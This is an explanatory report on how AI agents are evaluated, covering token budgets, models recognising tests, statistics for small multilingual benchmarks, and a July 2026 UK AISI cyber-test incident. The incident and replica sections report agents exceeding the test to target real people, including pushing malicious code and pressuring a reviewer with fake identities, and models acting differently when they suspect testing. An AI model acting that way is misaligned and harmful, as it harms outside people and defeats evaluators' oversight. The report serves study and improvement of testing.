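Testers usually set an agent's budget as a limit on the total tokens the model reads and writes. An agent that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was about to succeed. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. The post doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or percentage points.

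*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for six models. The table shows how much the average score rose above the highest limit that testers commonly use.

| Benchmark | Highest usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TerminalBench** (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
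| **SWE-Bench Pro** (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| **FrontierMath** (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| **HealthBench** (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small software gains don't contradict the 25% figure, because some published tests stop at 1 million tokens or fewer, and most of the improvement comes between that point and the highest usual limit. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

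The scoring was also generous. A run counted as a success if any of the model's answers was right, and in half the runs the model found out after each attempt whether its answer was correct. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give that feedback. Without it, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points.

In the third joint test, doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, but newer models make better use of a large budget. On AISI's cyber tasks, one recent model with 2.5 million tokens had an 80% chance of completing work that takes a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could do work that takes about four hours. A limit that was high enough last year may therefore be too low for newer models.

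Raising the token limit is a problem for a national tester with little money. Suppose a test has 100 tasks with five attempts each, and tokens cost $2 per million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt raises the maximum cost from $1,000 to $10,000 per model, or to $100,000 per model if the test is run in ten languages.

Testers can use less compute by extending only a sample of the failed runs. Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks once and solves 60 within 1 million tokens. The tester picks 10 of the 40 failures at random and extends those runs to 10 million tokens. If 4 of them succeed, the estimated score at the higher limit is 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. With only 10 tasks in the sample, the true score could be anywhere from about 67 to 87, but the tester knows that the original 60 was too low. AISI has also released optstop, a free tool that stops a test once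 its results are precise enough, and is working on ways to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs.

The right token limit depends on the purpose of the test. A farm advice service that allows 20,000 tokens per answer should test with 20,000, while a test of what a well-funded attacker could do needs far more. Using the same limit for every language can also be unfair, because many models need more tokens per word in scripts such as Odia, so an agent gets less done within the limit.

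### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer did better than its predecessors.

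The result depends on the questions researchers ask, and using a fixed set instead of questions chosen for each model lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08. All the models tended to rate transcripts written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a tester who mixes transcripts from different models may partly be measuring writing style.

Other researchers look for mentions of testing in a model's written reasoning, but this misses a model that recognises a test without writing it down. A third method is to look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such signs in all six models it examined, but outside testers rarely have the access to commercial models' internals that this method requires.

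Models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. When recognition does have an effect, a model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

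A test can become less useful if evaluators even suspect that the model recognises it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a safety assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### Would local detail make a test harder to recognise?

The answer is conjecture, because none of these studies varied the amount of local detail or noise. The evidence is better on which features reveal that a conversation is a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify conversations from ordinary tests and from real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the test conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions.

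A Hindi exam question has the same format as an English one, so writing questions locally probably isn't enough to keep a model from recognizing a test. A farmer's rambling voice message, with a pump in the background and one word misheard, looks much less like an exam. But an invented farmer who mentions his village, a festival and a rare crop variety in one sentence may seem more artificial than a plain question.

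To check whether local details or faults affect how often a model recognises a test, testers could show it the same questions with and without them and compare how often it calls each version a test. They should also include real messages, to check that the model doesn't call everything a test.

### The UK cyber-testing incident

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. Staff gave them access to the real internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

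UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing the code. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

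Internet access made these actions possible, but other faults in the test contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The instructions also didn't forbid using the internet to deceive people, and nobody had set up monitoring to stop a run in progress. AISI could have fixed all three faults without making the test less realistic. Better instructions alone would not have been enough, because some agents went beyond the test even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

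AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Staff must now justify it, and AISI is building finer controls over what agents can reach. These changes make the tests safer but less like deployment. An agent that can't download a tool may fail a task that a real attacker would complete, and a closed test can't show how an agent treats real people outside the test.

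The open test didn't fully answer that question either, because AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood they were acting in the real world. Telling a model it is in a simulation can add to the confusion. Anthropic reported four other incidents in which an evaluator told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Testers therefore need to check the connection itself before every run.

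### Offline replicas

Testers can also build an offline copy of the real environment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July incident in simulated replicas. Mythos 5 often reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that the people it was targeting were simulated. This was true in the replicas, but its reasons for believing so were invalid, so the same reasoning could also lead it to attack real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

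Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a replica is harder to interpret. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models should also be safer in real use if the cause was training, but they may not be if they behaved better because they recognised the test.

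Testers could separate the two explanations by changing the model's internal activity so that it treats the test as real. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which this made a specially trained model behave in a test as it did with real users. A national tester would need the developer's help to try this on a commercial model.

Replicas can still reveal differences between models. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2026 test in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But convincing replicas are hard to build. In another AISI experiment, an agent in a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and identified a staff member, despite measures to prevent this.

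### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can reuse real conversations instead of inventing realistic surroundings. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used for improving models, and automatically removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used the results to predict how the new model would behave in real use, and compared the predictions with its actual behaviour after each release.

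GPT-5.2 showed signs of thinking it was being tested about as rarely in these tests as in real conversations, with all three measures within a factor of 2.6. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the tests correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

The exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, partly because many rates had barely changed. Its largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This was 21 times as common in real use as predicted, mainly because the test environment didn't match the real one closely enough.

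Agents are harder to test this way because their tools can change files or send messages. The team replayed coding sessions from OpenAI's own staff and had a model simulate the tools' replies, so the agent couldn't change anything outside the test. The simulating model could use a copy of the original code, past tool replies and read-only network access. When a second model had to pick out the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it was essentially guessing. When the simulating model lacked those aids, the second model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

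The method can miss rare harms. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Developers can supplement the sample with tests based on known failures. OpenAI reports that improving a model on tests built from real incidents also made it safer in use.

Outside testers rarely have access to a developer's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. On average, predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat is still useful for a rough estimate, but the team checked it only against ChatGPT use, and it may work less well for a service such as farm advice in Bihar.

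Such a service could use its own conversations if its users agreed. Removing names might not protect them, because a crop, a plot size and an illness could identify someone in a small village. Taking out those details too would remove much of the local content the test needs. The service could keep the details if it tested an open-weight model on its own computers. To test a commercial model, it would usually have to send the conversations to an outside company.

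## Sample size, comparability and leaked questions

A farm advice service that builds a test from its own users' questions may have only 100 usable questions after people have removed private details and checked the answers. If a model gets half of them right and the questions are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving that interval takes four times as many questions. A test of this size can identify a very poor model, but it can't rank several similar ones.

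### Twenty topics are not a hundred questions

Many small tests reach 100 questions by covering the same topic several times. The cultural half of *XL-SafetyBench* has 20 taboos per country, with five scenarios for each. A model that does well on one scenario about the Turkish custom involving bread will probably do well on the other four, so they add less information than the first.

The *intra-cluster correlation*, written ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 if answers on one topic are no more alike than answers on different topics, and 1 if a model always gets a topic's questions all right or all wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, where *m* is the number of questions per topic:

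- design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ
- effective sample size = number of questions / design effect

With five questions per topic and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 100 questions give as much information as about 33 independent ones. The interval widens to 17 points either way. The table shows other ways to split 100 questions into topics, with the same correlation and a score of 50%.

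| Topics × questions per topic | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 50 × 2 | 67 | ±12 points |
| 20 × 5 | 33 | ±17 points |
| 10 × 10 | 18 | ±23 points |

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further correction for tests with few topics. It lowers the 33 to about 29 and widens the interval to 18 points.

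The true correlation in *XL-SafetyBench* may be higher or lower than 0.5. If it were 0.5, the 23-point gap between GPT-5.4's scores on Korean taboos (75%) and Turkish ones (52%) would have a margin of error of ±22 points, so the gap would be only just larger than chance could explain. The 9-point gap between Korea and Japan could easily be due to chance. The researchers consider 100 scenarios enough to compare countries but too few for strong conclusions about single taboos or categories.

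Measured correlations vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial machines, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the average correlation within a rule is 0.9. Its roughly 5,000 questions therefore count as about 130, and the confidence interval grows from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports smaller effects for two other tests. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics test, are 250 problems that each appear in ten languages. Accounting for this nearly doubles the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The same correction barely changes the standard error for RACE-H, a reading test.

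A team with money for 80 more questions should therefore spend it on new topics. Asking the model each existing question several times is cheaper and also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example in which question difficulty is spread evenly and asking each question four times halves the variance of the score. That would narrow an interval of ±10 points to ±7, but more repeats could not bring it below about ±6, because the test still has the same 100 questions.

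### When the usual formula fails

The usual formula can also give intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

The failure is worst near 0% and 100%, where many safety scores lie. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 20 prompts, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved the model safe. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 16%. For small tests with related questions, even the corrected formula gives intervals that are too narrow, and Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods, which combine the results with a stated starting assumption about the score.

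Comparing two models is more precise if both answer the same questions. Suppose one scores 60% and the other 50% on 100 independent questions. If the tester treats the results as unrelated, the 10-point difference has an interval of ±14 points. But models tend to fail the same questions, so comparing their scores question by question gives a narrower interval. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to just under ±10 points, which barely excludes a difference of zero.

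### Comparing scores between countries

That method isn't available when two countries use different questions. Suppose a model scores 70% on a Kenyan test in Kiswahili and 55% on a Nepali test in Nepali. The model may know less about Nepal or read Nepali less well, or the Nepali test may have harder questions.

Shared *anchor items* can narrow this down. The two teams could add the same 200 questions on subjects such as arithmetic or first aid to both tests, with translations of similar quality. If the model does much worse on these in Nepali, language probably explains part of the 15-point gap. If it does equally well in both languages, the gap more likely comes from the local questions.

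Anchor items can't show whether those local questions are harder or the model knows less about Nepal. Giving each local set to residents of the country it covers can help tell which. If Kenyan adults average 85% and Nepali adults 84%, the sets are about equally hard for the people they are meant for, and the model probably serves Nepal less well. If Nepali adults average only 65%, much of the gap may come from the questions.

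The anchors also have to be genuinely shared. The shared harm topics in *XL-SafetyBench* don't qualify, because the requests under each topic include local details and may differ in difficulty.

Using different translation methods can also skew the comparison, because models tend to score higher on translations by a language model than on human ones. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, models scored 94.1% on human translations of the reading test Belebele and 97.7% on translations by a language model. If Kenya hired translators and Nepal used a model, Kiswahili could look harder than Nepali for that reason alone.

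### Finding a question that is unfairly hard in one language

A Telugu question is unfair if it is harder for the model than its other Telugu results would predict. Educational testers call this *differential item functioning*. A low score alone doesn't make a question unfair, since the model may be weaker in Telugu generally.

To look for it, a tester needs results from many models. For each question, the tester compares models tested in English with models tested in Telugu that have similar scores on the rest of the test. If 70% of the English group get a question right but only 25% of the Telugu group do, the question needs checking. The item response model described earlier makes this comparison more precise by estimating a separate difficulty for each question in each language, using anchor items to align the two scales.

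*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, in an average language, 48.3% of MGSM items and 31.8% of MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. For a model whose ability matched an item's difficulty, the average shift across both benchmarks changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, or about 38 points among the items that differed significantly.

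Chance can't explain these results, since a check at the usual 5% level would flag only about 12 of 250 fair questions. The results also weaken the comparison between language skill and local knowledge in *The Masked Advantage*, which assumed that a question is equally difficult in both languages. It is hard to estimate how much this affects the study, because shifts in difficulty in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average.

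A flagged question may still be a good one, so native speakers should check it for a mistranslation, an ambiguous word or a wrong answer key, and keep it if they find none. Deleting every flagged question would remove nearly half of MGSM and could hide a real weakness, such as trouble with Telugu number words. The method also misses bad translation that makes every question harder by the same amount, because no question stands out. The results then look like those of a model that is weak in Telugu.

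### Which language loses more under noise?

Score losses are hard to compare across languages even when the questions match. If noise lowers a model's score from 80% to 60% in English and from 40% to 28% in a local language, the English score falls by more points (20 versus 12), but the local-language score loses a larger share of its starting value (30% versus 25%).

| Measure of loss | English | Local language | Hit harder |
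|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 20 | 12 | English |
| Share of the clean score kept | 75% | 70% | Local language |
| Increase in wrong answers | 100% | 20% | English |
| Share kept above the level of guessing, with four options | 64% | 20% | Local language |

All four rows describe the same results. The English score falls by more points partly because it started higher. The last row applies only to a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%. On such a test, the local score starts 15 points above guessing and ends only 3 points above it, so the model has lost most of whatever ability it showed.

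The right measure depends on the decision. If a developer has equal numbers of users in both languages and wants to prevent the most noise-related errors, it should compare points lost. Noise causes 200 extra wrong answers per 1,000 questions in English and 120 in the local language. A health ministry deciding whether to launch the service should look at the scores in noise, where 720 of 1,000 local-language answers are wrong, compared with 400 in English. Publishing all four original scores lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

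A small test may not show whether the two languages' losses differ. With 100 independent questions per language and a correlation of 0.5 between clean and noisy results, the 8-point difference between the losses has an interval of about ±13 points, so it could be zero.

### The worst group needs its own interval

An average over all users can hide poor results for one group, so testers often also report the score of the lowest-scoring group. That score is based on far fewer questions than the average. In the benchmark card for the invented health line, Maithili speakers got the right decision in 63% of calls under stressed conditions. If that was 25 of 40 calls, the Wilson interval runs from 47% to 76%. The interval for all 400 calls would be much narrower, but it would not measure the uncertainty in the Maithili figure.

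Picking the lowest result also exaggerates the problem. Suppose the service is right 78% of the time for each of ten groups, and the tester plays 40 calls for each. The lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 68%, just by chance. A reader who sees only that figure would conclude that the service works less well for one group, although it is equally accurate for all ten.

The simplest correction is to use a wider interval for each group. With ten groups, 99.5% intervals are about 40% wider than 95% intervals and keep the chance that any of them misses its true value to roughly 5%. *evalci* (2026), a free statistics program, applies related corrections to every comparison between models, including those within subsets of a benchmark, not just those a tester wants to publish. A team could also find the worst group with one set of questions and measure it again with a fresh set, which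 removes the bias from picking the lowest score.

A bad result from a small group is still worth following up. A score of 63% from 40 calls, for example, is a good reason to collect 200 more.

### One model, three institutes, different scores

The intervals so far assume that everyone runs the test in the same way. In late 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) checked how much testers' choices affect the results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks.

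On GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason before answering. The model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how long the model's reasoning could be. After the fix, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

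The gap on SQuAD2.0 came from deliberate choices. This reading test includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

| Institute | Worked examples | Reasoning before answering | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, adjusted for this test | 82.7 |

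None of the three made a mistake. The basic instructions show roughly what a casual user gets, and the detailed ones show what a careful developer can get. But the gap between the British and American results was more than 20 times as large as either margin of error (±0.4 and ±0.3). Testers could show the effect of their choices by publishing the range of scores under several reasonable set-ups.

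The institutes also planned to agree more clearly on methods before future tests, including by writing down the plan in advance. This matters even more for local tests because each country may have a different team, and differences in the teams' prompts alone could produce a nine-point gap between two countries.

Only the US ran the third test, a version of MMLU in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English for every language, which may have helped the English score most. The network suggested writing the examples in each language next time.

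### Right once or right every time

As with the office agents, an average score doesn't show whether a model always fails on the same questions or occasionally fails on any of them. If a model has an independent 3% chance of error on each question, only 54% of users who ask 20 questions will get correct answers to all of them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency with 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. One family asks about the colours of letters in a picture of a neon sign. A model passes a family only if it answers all four related versions correctly across repeated tries.

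| Top five of 18 models | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in every family | 100% |
| Families passed consistently | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The leading models could therefore do every type of task, but not all of them dependably. The gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 for the least. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

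The 86% score doesn't estimate everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The team calculates intervals using each of the 136 families as the unit, rather than each question, so a score near 86% is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

Local testers could use this design. Four versions of a question about a fertiliser subsidy add little to the effective sample size, but they can show whether a farmer's choice of words changes the answer. Testers would report the average score and the share of topics for which the model answers every version correctly.

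### Leaked questions and outside checks

Once questions are public, developers may train on them, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. A model can then repeat memorised answers. A given number of leaked questions distorts the score more on a small test than on a large one. If 20 of 100 questions have leaked and a model has memorised all 20 answers, its score could rise from 50% to 60% without the model becoming more useful. Local tests based on old exam papers are especially at risk, since the papers and marking schemes may have been online for years.

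Keeping questions private reduces the risk of leaks but makes mistakes harder to find. Ingimundarson and colleagues could find the Icelandic science item that repeated one word 399 times because the test was public. They didn't check the multiple-choice version of another Icelandic test, for which a language model had written the incorrect answer options, because that version was unpublished. If one of its questions has two correct answers, outsiders can't easily notice.

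*Humanity's First Exam* has 112 public questions and 432 private ones, and models take it without internet access, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Outsiders can judge the style and quality of the public questions, but they have to trust that the private ones are similar. A local team could go further by letting a few independent native speakers read the private questions under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing old questions when it replaces them.

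Having both sets also gives a rough check for leaks. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it may have been trained on the public ones. But with 100 independent questions in each set and scores near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of 14 points, so a small leak would go unnoticed.

Testing a commercial model usually sends the private questions to its developer, so the team needs an agreement about whether the developer can store them or train on them. Cutting off internet access keeps the model from finding a published answer key, but it also removes the web search that a farm advice service may need to find this season's subsidy.

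### Answers that expire

Local tests contain many facts that might change before the next test, such as a subsidy rate, a minister's name or the documents needed for a pension, because these are what people ask about.

An outdated answer key can favour models that give users worse advice. Suppose 15 of 100 answers change in a year and nobody updates the key. A new model that knows the current rules loses up to 15 points, while an old model that still gives last year's answers loses none.

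Adding a date to a question, such as "in March 2026", keeps the answer correct but tests recall of past facts. A service that needs current advice should keep the question undated and have someone check the answer key before each round. The team can mark each item with the dates of its last and next checks. Replacing expired questions changes the difficulty of the test, so the stable questions should stay in every edition as anchor items for comparing results across years, as long as they don't leak.

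### The minimum to report

A local evaluation should publish at least the following:

- the users and tasks it is meant to represent, and who wrote and checked the questions
- the number of questions and of separate topics, with an interval that allows for related questions
- the model version, provider, prompt, settings, tools and number of tries per question
- the scoring method and, if a model judge was involved, its error rates in each language
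- the clean and degraded scores on the same questions, instead of only the loss
- a separate score, sample size and interval for each language and important group, with a correction if it singles out the worst
- how often the model was right on every try, for tasks where users depend on consistency
- which questions match those in other countries' tests, and how the team translated them
- which questions are public and since when, and who outside the team has checked the private ones
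- the date on which someone last checked the local facts in the answer key
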